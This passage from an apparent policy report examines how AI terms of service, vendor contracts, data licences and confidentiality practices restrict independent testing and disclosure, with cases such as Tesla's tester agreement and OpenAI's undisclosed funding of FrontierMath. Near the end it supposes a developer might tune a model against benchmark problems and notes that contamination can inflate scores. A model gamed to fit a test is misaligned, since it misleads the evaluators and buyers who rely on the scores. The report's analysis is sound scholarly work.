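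Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access but said it would keep providing API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", which it described as standard practice. According to The Decoder, Anthropic did not clarify whether the cut-off would affect that work. *Silent Updates* does not mention Anthropic's assurance, which weakens its use of the case. The dispute is good evidence that a developer will enforce a competing-use restriction against a major rival, but much weaker evidence that developers use these restrictions to stop safety tests.

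It also shows that a developer can enforce such a clause with little effort. Anthropic switched off an account and gave its reasons to the press. OpenAI could respond in the press and fall back on its own models, but a small evaluator that lost access halfway through a study might be able to do neither. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern API use by any organisation that accepts them, not only by competitors, and the statement about continued testing concerned OpenAI alone. Buying Claude from a cloud company would not avoid the issue, because AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out Anthropic's terms for customers who use Claude through Amazon.

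### Two broader surveys

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) and *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) also examined the terms of AI products, but neither set out to count the clauses that limit disclosure.

| Survey | Terms examined | What the researchers coded | Closest finding on disclosure or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
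| *Silent Updates* | Nine developers, plus seven hosts | Versions, updates, safety reports and permission to benchmark | Six of nine developers restrict benchmarking or may do so |
| Davidson and colleagues | Five developers, November 2025 | Prohibited uses | Bans on breaching safeguards may cover safety tests |
| Newman and Sawicki | 86 tools, January to May 2025 | Copyright and dispute terms | 13 of 86 require confidential dispute proceedings |

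Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, checked the other companies' terms against the list, and added any clauses it lacked. They sorted the clauses into 15 categories, such as weapons, privacy and misinformation. Anthropic has terms in all 15 and xAI in seven, partly because the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings.

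The study mentions benchmarking only once, when it says that companies building their own AI may struggle to use other developers' models as a benchmark without breaching the terms. Its more useful finding is that ordinary usage rules can also block safety tests. All five companies prohibit abuse of their platforms, and such rules often cover attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that independent research of this kind would breach the terms, even when its purpose is to find weaknesses. One of the five is DeepSeek, which *Silent Updates* lists among the three developers without a benchmarking or competing-use restriction. Researchers might therefore be free to measure the error rate of DeepSeek's model but not to test how easily someone could trick it into giving dangerous answers.

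Permission can be hard to get even where the terms offer it. OpenAI bars use for national security or intelligence purposes without its review and approval, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting that review. They also had trouble working out which of Google's several policies applied to its Gemini models. A researcher who cannot identify the rules may well study a different model, and nobody would record that choice as an effect of the contract.

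Newman and Sawicki studied a much larger sample of 86 tools. They drew it, after exclusions, from a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. At least two research assistants read each set of terms, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any differences. This is a stronger coding method than using a single rater, but they applied it to different questions: who may use the material that users submit, who pays if the output infringes copyright, and how users can bring a claim.

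The terms of 13 of the 86 tools surveyed require dispute proceedings to be kept confidential, which is the only secrecy term the survey coded. Twelve of those 13 also have arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. If a chatbot's bad advice harmed a user, a claim under such terms might leave no public record for other users to find. More disputes may be confidential than these figures suggest, because 47 tools in total have arbitration clauses, and some arbitration bodies and state laws impose confidentiality even when the contract does not mention it.

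Several of their other results affect anyone who relies on published permission to test. The terms of 83 tools allow changes without the other side's consent, and 47 require no meaningful notice of a change, so a test could comply with the terms when an evaluator plans it but breach them by the time it runs. Terms for 58 tools include a clause that aims to cancel promises made outside the contract, so a customer might not be able to rely on a reassuring press statement that led them to sign up. For 64 tools, someone who breaches the terms may have to compensate the provider for certain losses or claims. Newman and Sawicki examined that duty because of copyright, but its wording could also worry a researcher who is unsure whether a test is allowed.

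### What published terms cannot show

The three surveys provide some evidence about who may test a system but almost none about who may report an incident, because none of them counted ordinary confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses. These are the clauses most likely to affect a hospital's warning to another hospital, and how common they are is still unknown.

Published terms also leave out whatever the parties negotiated in private. Newman and Sawicki excluded four business products, including IBM Watson, because their sellers rely heavily on private documents. They also excluded five cloud services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because those products raise different copyright questions. These exclusions make sense in a study of public copyright and dispute terms, but they remove many of the contracts that a hospital or government agency would sign. A large customer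 may have negotiated a right to publish its tests, or it may have accepted stricter secrecy in return for a discount. Even public terms can vary between customers of one company. Luma, which is in the sample, takes a broad copyright licence over material from free users and a narrower one over material from paying users.

A survey of documents also cannot show how often developers enforce a clause. The dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI became news because both companies are famous. A developer can send a warning email or suspend a small account without publicity, so a count of known disputes would give only a minimum. Whether a court would uphold the clause is a separate question, and many disputes would end long before a court considered it.

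None of the three surveys measured deterrence, the effect that matters most here. *Silent Updates* says only that the clauses may discourage outside evaluation. Davidson and colleagues worked entirely from documents and suggest interviewing affected researchers next. Newman and Sawicki cite earlier research on contract terms in general, suggesting that companies keep using unenforceable terms partly because they still discourage people. They also cite a finding that only 0.2% of internet users in a large sample clicked through to the terms at all, and a clause cannot directly deter people who never read it. If benchmarking restrictions do deter tests, they probably deter mostly universities, hospitals and companies whose lawyers check the terms, which are also the organisations best placed to run a careful test.

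In the database industry, Databricks blames the DeWitt clause for the many published comparisons that hide product names. Databricks was promoting its own change of policy at the time, so its account is not neutral. If its account is right, researchers still tested the products, but the clause made them leave out the names, which buyers needed most. A survey of AI evaluators would therefore have to ask whether contracts had led them to withhold product names, delay tests or abandon them.

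## What negotiated contracts show once they become public

### How a private contract comes to light

Outsiders can read some negotiated contracts, often because a public agency signed them. In the United States, public-records laws require agencies to release a document to anyone who asks for it, unless an exemption applies. City councils also publish contracts before they vote on them. The City of Santa Ana's *Agreements for Automated License Plate Recognition Camera Installation and Maintenance* (2025), a 110-page packet for a council meeting in California, includes a seller's terms for a police camera system.

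Contracts between private companies become public in other ways. A regulator can order the companies to hand them over. A lawsuit can put parts of a contract into court filings, although the parties often redact the terms they care about most. Public companies must tell investors about important deals. People also tell journalists about prices, probably without permission.

The contracts that become public are not a random sample. Anyone can request a county hospital's contract, but usually not an identical contract that a private hospital signed. Public agencies also differ in how they respond to requests. Selin and Butcher (2024) studied how 248 state agencies handled the same records request and found that an agency's function, policy mission and leadership influenced what it disclosed. The strictness of state law explained only part of the difference.

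The resulting bias could go in either direction. Journalists tend to publicise the clauses that look worst, so the best-known examples may be harsher than most. But the contracts with the strictest secrecy are the least likely to reach journalists. A public contract can prove that someone signed a particular clause, but not how common that clause is.

### What a confidentiality label does under a records law

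An agency can withhold a document only under an exemption in the public-records law, even if it has promised the seller to keep the document secret. Sellers usually cite the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the contract's wording can indirectly affect whether that exemption applies.

The US Supreme Court decided the leading case on the federal Freedom of Information Act, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, in 2019. It held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause can provide that assurance but can't show that the owner keeps the information private, so a seller that gives the same test report to anyone who asks would have a weak claim to confidentiality.

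Many state laws define a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A confidentiality clause is good evidence that the owner took such steps, but it does very little to show that the information has that value.

Suppose the hospital with the triage tool is public, and a journalist asks for its records on missed sepsis cases. The developer would struggle to claim the hospital's own count as a trade secret, though the hospital would have to protect patients' identities. It is harder to say whether the developer's report on how it validated the tool is a trade secret, because a rival might learn something from it. An email thread about the failure probably contains both kinds of information, and someone at the hospital would have to separate them.

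Someone who requests contract records may not get much help from the agency. Federal agencies normally notify a company when someone requests information it has marked confidential, and let the company object before release. The company has lawyers and good reason to object broadly, while the records officer gains little by contesting those objections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that governments address this before they buy, by weighing a seller's openness alongside its price and making data-sharing a condition of the contract.

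### Forty-two requests about government algorithms

In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), US law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how well public records laws work for algorithms. They sent 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs, which governments used for tasks such as assessing defendants before trial and screening reports of child abuse. They wanted to learn what policy choices each program contained and whether it was useful and fair.

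Only Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, provided both its algorithm and substantial detail about how the makers developed it. Some of the other agencies and courts relied on secrecy. The Arnold Foundation, a charity that supplied a pre-trial assessment tool, had agreements that restricted what courts could disclose about the tool, so requests for such terms do not come only from commercial sellers.

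But Brauneis and Goodman concluded that agencies' lack of information was a bigger obstacle than excessive claims of trade secrecy. Often the agency had never recorded what it wanted the program to achieve or how it had checked the results, or had never obtained the details from the contractor.

Deleting a confidentiality clause would not produce a validation study that nobody had carried out. The contract would also have to require the seller to give the agency useful records. Getting such records may be harder for an agency that now buys a chatbot built on another company's model, since even the seller may know little about how that company trained the model.

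Asking the seller directly does not always help either. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what AI sellers tell public agencies, scores examples of real answers about training data on a scale of one to three. A company that sells object detection for cities received the lowest score for answering that its staff had curated proprietary datasets, using proprietary methods, legally and "exceeding industry best-practice standards". A seller of writing software received the highest score for explaining that it trains on a random sample of text from free, non-business accounts after removing identifying details.

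The better answer gives an agency something to check and probably wouldn't help a rival. At least for this question, a seller can often give a useful answer without revealing a trade secret.

### Police contracts and the press

Vigilant Solutions, which sold licence-plate readers to police, went much further than marking documents confidential. Its cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and checks them against lists of wanted vehicles. A misread plate can lead officers to stop the wrong driver, so the error rate matters to the public.

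The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, uncovered Vigilant's terms. The terms, quoted in Techdirt's *Company Uses Bogus Polls And Gag Orders To Protect Image* (2014), required police to obtain written consent before publishing any publicity material that mentioned the license-plate database. The rule was "specifically intended to prohibit users from cooperating with any media outlet" to draw attention to the system. Techdirt reported in an update that Vigilant had changed the terms after they became public.

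The change was smaller than it sounds, because Vigilant Solutions' *Hosted Database Use Agreement* (2016) also required written consent for publicity, though for different reasons. The agreement said that publicity might help criminals avoid the cameras, and that Vigilant wanted to protect its competitive interests and keep media messages consistent. Police also had to agree "not to voluntarily provide ANY information, including interviews" about the products to the media without consent, and not to use proprietary materials or information in a disparaging way.

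The clause restricts only what a police force discloses "voluntarily," so a reporter could still obtain documents through a records request, which the force must answer by law. But an officer who noticed that the cameras kept confusing two letters could not call a reporter unprompted, and a records request works best when the reporter already suspects what to ask for.

The agreement's general confidentiality clause is even broader. It covers any information that police obtain through their status as users, lasts indefinitely, and forbids disclosure to any third party except as needed to carry out the agreement. It has no exception for disclosures required by law. To answer a records request, police would have to rely on the records law overriding the contract, and someone in the department would need to know that it does.

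Fear of helping criminals is a reasonable ground for hiding where the cameras are, but a poor one for hiding how often they make mistakes. Vigilant could also easily enforce the publicity clause, because a breach could lead to immediate termination. A department that relies on the database every day may worry more about losing access than about a claim for damages.

Newer police contracts contain milder limits. Motorola Solutions now sells Vigilant's products, and an addendum published by the City of Santa Ana (2025) bars the police from giving logins to officers of other agencies without Motorola's written consent. Motorola's published terms use the same wording, so the city probably accepted the standard clause instead of negotiating its own.

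Under that clause, officers from a neighbouring force who doubted a match would need Motorola's permission to log in and check it, but the clause would not stop Santa Ana from telling them that the match was wrong. Motorola's terms also refer customers who buy its commercial data to a separate data licence, so someone who obtains the main addendum may not have every rule that applies.

A police agreement from Flock Safety (2026), which sells license plate readers, appeared online in February 2026. It defines a "Permitted Purpose" that includes genuine police investigations and archiving for evidence. A department that wanted a university to measure how often the cameras misread plates would have to argue that the study fits that definition.

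Like the terms of many AI tools, the Flock agreement also cancels earlier promises, which could include a salesperson's assurance that the department may publish its own error counts. A public buyer therefore needs any permission to test or publish to be in the signed document.

### Developers and their cloud partners

The contracts between large developers and the companies that fund them are much harder to see. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the companies had disclosed by September 2024 and what was public by January 2025.

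The public already knew that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. The FTC found further terms in private documents. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API, so it could not release a new model by itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or offer customers a much better model directly. Multiple partnerships also restricted how far the developer could share the benefits of the arrangement with other cloud companies.

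According to the FTC staff, the contracts also gave the cloud companies information, including model specifications, development methods, and processes for testing and deploying models. One cloud company saw weekly revenue figures. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and at least one allowed employees to work inside the other company. One of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

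At least one cloud company also had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which competing-use restrictions commonly forbid ordinary customers to do. A developer can enforce such a restriction against a small company while negotiating a different rule with an investor, and the small company has no way to know about the investor's terms.

The same pattern could matter for safety. An engineer from the cloud company who works inside the developer might hear about a serious flaw in a model long before a hospital does. The cloud company may also sell that model to hospitals through its platform. The FTC's findings don't make clear whether its contract would let it warn them, because the staff were studying competition. The areas they marked for further attention were access to computing and talent, the cost of switching suppliers, and the business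 advantages of inside information.

Even after a government investigation, much of the contract text remains secret. The staff combined or anonymised information to protect trade secrets, and the public version contains many redactions. Readers often learn that "at least one" partnership has a particular term, but not which partnership. The staff also warned against applying their findings to other partnerships. A regulator can therefore know much more than it can publish, which helps with enforcement but is of little use to a customer choosing a model.

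Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) later described the report's significance as uncertain under the new administration, but this uncertainty is about what the government will do next rather than what the contracts contained.

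### What data licences keep secret

Developers also sign contracts with the publishers and platforms that supply their training data, and the companies often announce these deals without disclosing most of the terms. When Amazon and the New York Times announced a licence in May 2025, they said that Amazon could train its models on the newspaper's news, cooking and sports content. Unnamed sources later revealed the price, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing*. The yearly payment was almost 1% of the newspaper's 2024 revenue.

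Price gets most of the press coverage. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp is worth more than $250 million, a figure from the *Wall Street Journal*, and that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Before going public, Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total. The Reddit figures help investors value the company but do not show users whether a particular post is in a particular model.

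Some deals keep even the buyer's name secret. J.S. Held's *AI Content Licensing Deals for Textual Works*, a table from a consulting firm, lists the buyer as "Confidential" in a deal with Taylor & Francis and in at least two with Wiley, both academic publishers. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists Oxford University Press as working with companies that develop language models, without naming them or giving other details.

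The uses that a licence permits may become public only when the parties have a dispute. Fastcase, a supplier of legal data, and Alexi, a company that uses AI to write legal research memos, are in court over what their licence allowed. According to the law firm Proskauer, Alexi asked the court in December 2025 to preserve its access to Fastcase's data during the case, arguing that using the data to generate memos with its AI models was consistent with the agreement. The court memo supporting its request is partly redacted, so lawyers who use Alexi can follow the argument but can't see everything in dispute.

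The answer matters directly to those lawyers. If Alexi lost the data, its memos might become less reliable, and customers who did not know about the licence would not know to check for a change. Most people would not call a weaker legal memo a safety problem, but a medical tool that lost its source of drug information could become less reliable in the same way.

### When exclusivity affects testing

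Most of the exclusivity in the known deals is commercial. When OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, a university could still test OpenAI's models through the API, subject to OpenAI's ordinary terms. A requirement that a developer release its models on a partner's cloud at the same time as on its own service might even help testers by giving them another way to access the models. None of the key terms in the FTC staff's summary of findings bars outside testing.

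A cloud restriction could still hinder an unusual test. If evaluators wanted to repeat Trask and colleagues' secure-enclave pilot on an independent company's cloud, a developer that had promised to use only one cloud might need its cloud partner's consent. This is a possible effect of the wording, but nobody has documented such a refusal.

Exclusivity directly restricts testing when it covers something the tester needs, such as the triage records the hospital promised to one developer. The developer may see this as protecting its investment in the data, but other hospitals are left with only the developer's own account of its system's accuracy.

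Publishers' deals seem less likely to have this effect. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* describes non-exclusive terms as the norm. The guide gives one practitioner's impression rather than a count, but the claim is plausible because a newspaper can sell the same archive several times. The guide is weak evidence about hospital or police records, where there may be only one supplier with the relevant data and one developer willing to pay for it.

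### Does secrecy about data hide safety information?

The price of a licence rarely matters for safety, but the identity of whoever supplied the training data can matter a great deal. Suppose an academic publisher retracts a medical study because it recommended a dangerous dose. A hospital that knew its AI tool was trained on that publisher's journals could check whether the tool repeated the advice. If the licence kept the developer's name secret, the hospital would not know it had a reason to check. The publisher could warn the developer, but perhaps not the developer's customers.

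Personal data raises a similar problem. A platform's licence may determine whether a developer receives deleted posts or only those still public. Someone who once described an illness in a forum has reason to care about that detail, but the deal's announcement is unlikely to include it.

Secrecy can also hide contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. An ordinary content licence could cause this by accident. If a textbook publisher licensed its whole catalogue, including practice exams, a model could do well on questions it had already seen. An evaluator who knew about the licence could write new questions. Otherwise, they might unknowingly report an inflated score.

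Confidential licences only partly explain why outsiders know so little about training data. Developers also collect data from public websites, use material from their own services and pay people to write or rank answers. They may keep these sources secret even when no contract with a supplier requires it, so publishing every data licence would leave most of the gaps in what outsiders know.

### What the EU and California require developers to publish

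The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's AI Office issued a six-page template for the summary in July 2025. It covers general information about the provider and the model, the sources of the data, and how the provider handled copyright limits and illegal content. The sources include non-public datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic (computer-generated) data. An accompanying notice explains how the summary should balance business confidentiality against the interests of other people.

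Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five of these summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish them had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could take enforcement action only from 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The January count therefore shows how little companies did before anyone could enforce the rule, and is a poor guide to what they have published since.

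California's AB 2013, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares what such laws require with the information people would need to achieve the laws' aims. It separates descriptions of the data from access to the data. The table uses this analysis and the EU template to show what a complete answer under each rule could reveal.

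| What an outsider may want to know | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer obtain non-public data? | Yes, in a section on non-public datasets | Yes, including whether it bought or licensed datasets |
| Did the data include personal information? | Partly, through the section on user data | Yes, as a general statement |
| Did the developer use synthetic data? | Yes | Yes |
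| What does the contract with a supplier allow? | No | No |
| Was a particular document or test question in the data? | No | No |

These rules can reveal that a licence exists, which some suppliers and buyers have not announced. They help less with the retracted medical study, because a general description of sources may not identify one publisher's journals. They do not help an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular exam was in a model's training data. Shen and colleagues describe a service that would help by giving a yes-or-no answer on whether a document was in the training data, but they do not match it to any existing law.

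Outsiders also cannot easily check a summary by testing the model. A model may have learned from a document without repeating it, and querying it cannot reveal whether the developer obtained someone's consent. Shen and colleagues suggest that consumers, data workers or data suppliers who know a summary is wrong may have to push for it to be verified.

But a confidentiality clause may stop a supplier from complaining in public, even if the supplier is one of the few people able to spot an error in the developer's summary. The usual exception for compelled disclosure would cover the summary, because AB 2013 requires it, but probably not a supplier's voluntary correction.

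The developer xAI has challenged California's training data law, AB 2013, in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The nonprofit CAIDP, which supports the law, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI treats personal data and copyrighted material it obtained from others as its own proprietary information.

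Both descriptions can be true, because a developer's choice and combination of sources could be valuable to a rival even if the developer owns none of the individual documents. It is harder to say whether a high-level summary would reveal enough for a rival to benefit.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). According to Mondaq, he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on generalisations and had not shown what was distinctive about its own datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that supporters expect the law to help the public identify risks, while opponents think it will stifle innovation.

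Two of xAI's rivals complied, which weakens the claim that any summary would destroy a dataset's value. It may also mean that companies can comply without revealing much. A vague summary is easy to defend against a trade-secret claim but of little use to a hospital or an evaluator. Adding detail would make it more useful but would also strengthen xAI's argument. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a decision before the end of 2026. If xAI wins on trade secrets, developers could have grounds to withhold even the fact that they licensed data.

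## Cases in which a contract delayed or restricted disclosure

A published contract shows what the parties agreed to, but not whether anyone withheld information because of it. The best evidence of that comes from cases in which people later explained what they had withheld and why. Such a case can prove that a clause had an effect at least once, but not how often clauses have that effect, because outsiders usually hear of a case only after the secrecy has failed. Journalists obtained the wording of Tesla's agreement with its test drivers. OpenAI's funding of a mathematics test became public when the company announced a record score. The evaluator METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report because METR had secured the right to say so.

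### Tesla's agreement with its test drivers

In October 2020, Tesla released a feature called Full Self-Driving (FSD) to a small group of employees and customers. Despite the name, the driver must supervise it at all times. Claims Journal reports that Tesla at first limited the test version to 2,000 customers, who used it on public streets among people who had not agreed to take part in the test.

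In September 2021, Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* reported that every tester had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Several testers confirmed the wording to Vice. The agreement barred testers from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides. It warned that many people "want Tesla to fail", and encouraged testers to post "responsibly and selectively" and to consider sharing fewer videos.

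The ban on media contact was a clear prohibition. The rest reads more like advice, but Tesla chose the testers and could withdraw the software at any time. It published no data on how the test version performed, so outsiders had to rely on the testers' videos.

One of those videos shows how the pressure worked. Galileo Russell, a tester with a YouTube channel, filmed his car driving under Seattle's monorail. The car swerved into a turn across a crossing, towards several pedestrians, and he had to brake and take the wheel. Russell deleted the full video after a critic's clip of the moment spread on Twitter. He said Tesla "doesn't want us sharing all of the clips", only the ones that look good, because people take the others out of context.

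Vice also approached at least eight testers for interviews. Three declined to speak on the record and four did not reply. One, citing the agreement, was willing to talk only anonymously and only if the reporter did not ask specifically about what the software could do. Most of those who declined said they were afraid of losing access to the software, not of a lawsuit. Two said they mainly wanted to avoid making Tesla look bad.

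People rarely explain their own silence like this, but the sample is tiny and the testers were fans. Many owned Tesla shares or ran fan clubs, so they might have protected the company without signing anything. Some of the gaps also had practical causes. Rafael Santoni, another tester, said he left out at least 90% of his testing time because publishing it would be too much work.

The agreement did not keep the software's failures secret, either. Kim Paquette, a tester in Rhode Island, posted a video of an 18-minute drive in which she had to intervene several times a minute. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* observed that hardly anyone seemed to follow the agreement and that Tesla had not removed the unflattering videos from YouTube. The agreement most clearly hindered journalists, who could watch a near miss but could not easily question the driver about it.

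### The regulator's objection

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to Tesla on 12 October 2021 that any agreement that might prevent or dissuade testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency was "unacceptable". NHTSA relies on drivers' complaints to find defects. NHTSA (2021) added that even limits on what testers could say publicly made it harder for the agency to obtain safety information.

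That last objection goes further than the SEC's case against J.P. Morgan, which concerned clients' freedom to contact the regulator. NHTSA's staff can also learn about a defect from a news story or a video, so an exception for reports to regulators would have addressed only part of the agency's complaint.

The letter came with an order for Tesla to answer four requests under oath by 1 November. NHTSA asked how testers accepted the agreement and requested copies of the customer and employee versions. It also asked whether ordinary owners had to accept similar terms to use Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system. The order covered any term that "limits or discourages in any way" what testers shared, which would include advice to post selectively.

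Tesla faced penalties of up to $22,992 a day, capped at about $115 million, but only for failing to answer NHTSA's letter properly. NHTSA did not order Tesla to drop the agreement, identify a law that the agreement broke, or point to a safety report that the agency had missed. The letter is good evidence that NHTSA saw the agreement as a threat to its work, but weaker evidence that the agreement had already deprived it of information.

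Tesla had already dropped the agreement by then. Soon after Vice's report, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that he did not know why Tesla used it and that the company probably didn't need it. On 11 October, the day before NHTSA's letter, he confirmed on Twitter that Tesla no longer used it. If the first customers signed when they joined, the agreement had been in use for about a year. The timing suggests that press coverage did more to end it than NHTSA's order.

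Tesla's reply to that order does not appear to be public. Its confidential reply of October 2021 answered a separate request from August, about crashes involving emergency vehicles. *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (Mihalascu, 2021) reported that Tesla asked NHTSA to keep that whole submission secret. Tesla did the same with its answer to another order two years later. For that later order, the public file contains only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order sent to Tesla* (2023), which explains that no public version exists.

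### Tesla's confidential crash reports

Tesla's more recent disputes are about what regulators may publish rather than what customers may say. Under a 2021 NHTSA order, carmakers must report crashes that injure or kill someone or require a vehicle to be towed, if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 crash reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver-assistance systems than any other company's customers, so the count alone does not show that Tesla's cars are less safe. In 99.9% of its reports, Tesla withholds its account of what happened from the public. It also withholds the software version and whether the system was designed for that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none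 of their accounts.

Lambert is matching the redacted reports to local news stories by details that remain public, such as the city, month, vehicle and time. This can show which crash a report describes, but not why it happened. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons.

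These redactions differ from the testers' agreement because NHTSA still receives the full reports and can look for a pattern in them. A tester who kept quiet might have left the agency with no report at all. The redactions keep the information from Tesla's customers, other road users and independent researchers. They result from Tesla's requests for confidentiality, which NHTSA grants, and not from a contract with customers.

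The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for more of the data. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* describes Tesla's argument that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of the software worked. In March 2026 a federal judge allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's crash accounts and software versions. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) notes that the agency had not shown that releasing the data on where Tesla designed the system to operate would cause harm.

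According to the summary in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions*, the judge looked at how Tesla itself normally treated the information, not at how the rest of the industry did. The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's habit of granting Tesla's requests, because Tesla had come to rely on it. A company that has always kept its crash accounts secret may therefore have a stronger claim to keep doing so, even if its rivals publish theirs.

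NHTSA could still refuse such requests. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that the agency's chief counsel decides whether a claim of confidentiality is justified, and asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact its crash details. The practice has continued elsewhere. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the public version of Tesla's answers to 21 NHTSA questions about its Cybercab, a self-driving car, contained no information.

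Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* describes emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked the Dutch road regulator, RDW, to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said Tesla could not send more information until the two sides had settled the matter.

RDW approved FSD a year later without publishing how it had evaluated the system. The emails show that Tesla pressured RDW, but not that the pressure changed what RDW disclosed, and RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. RDW did not explain how the results of its own tests could reveal Tesla's secrets. Regulators in six other European countries also declined to release data on FSD's testing or performance.

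### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

A secrecy clause can also bind an organisation that outsiders rely on for an independent measurement. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of how well AI systems handle very hard mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch's contract barred it from saying so publicly without OpenAI's permission.

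Before the benchmark's November launch, Epoch asked for permission to disclose its connection to OpenAI, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch acknowledged the connection on the day of the announcement, thanking OpenAI for its "support" in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper.

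For several weeks, readers could not know that one of the companies to be ranked on FrontierMath had paid for it. The footnote omitted who owned the problems and who had seen the answers. Epoch explained this later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, after contributors and researchers raised concerns. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch was withholding.

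Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written consent to share the problems or answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models whenever it liked, while its competitors depended on Epoch to run it. Readers comparing o3's score with a competitor's would have wanted to know about this difference in access.

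The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements too, but these only required them to keep the problems secret. According to an online post that The Decoder cites, most of them believed that Epoch alone would use their work. Anyone who did not want to help OpenAI develop its models had no chance to refuse.

The contract only partly explains why many contributors did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the project. The clause kept OpenAI's name from the public, but Epoch AI says that the agreement did not stop it from telling every contributor that an AI company was involved. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later said that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians. This suggests that he thought better terms were possible, but it does not show what OpenAI would have accepted.

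OpenAI also promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. A spoken promise can be binding, but to enforce it Epoch would have had to prove what the two sides had said, and outsiders had no text to examine. The promise also covered only training. A developer can exclude test problems from training but still run every new version of a model on them and keep whichever changes raise the score. Over time this would fit the model to the test, although nobody has shown that OpenAI did this.

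Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's reported score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen. Epoch was holding back the solutions to a set of problems for this purpose, but the set was not ready when OpenAI announced its result, and Epoch was still preparing it when critics raised the issue.

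A test of 50 problems can reveal a badly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one. A model with a true success rate of 25% would solve 12 or 13 of them on average, and between 7 and 18 about 95% of the time. If o3 had solved only one or two, the published score would have looked very doubtful, but if it had solved ten, the result would not have shown whether access to the other problems had helped it a little.

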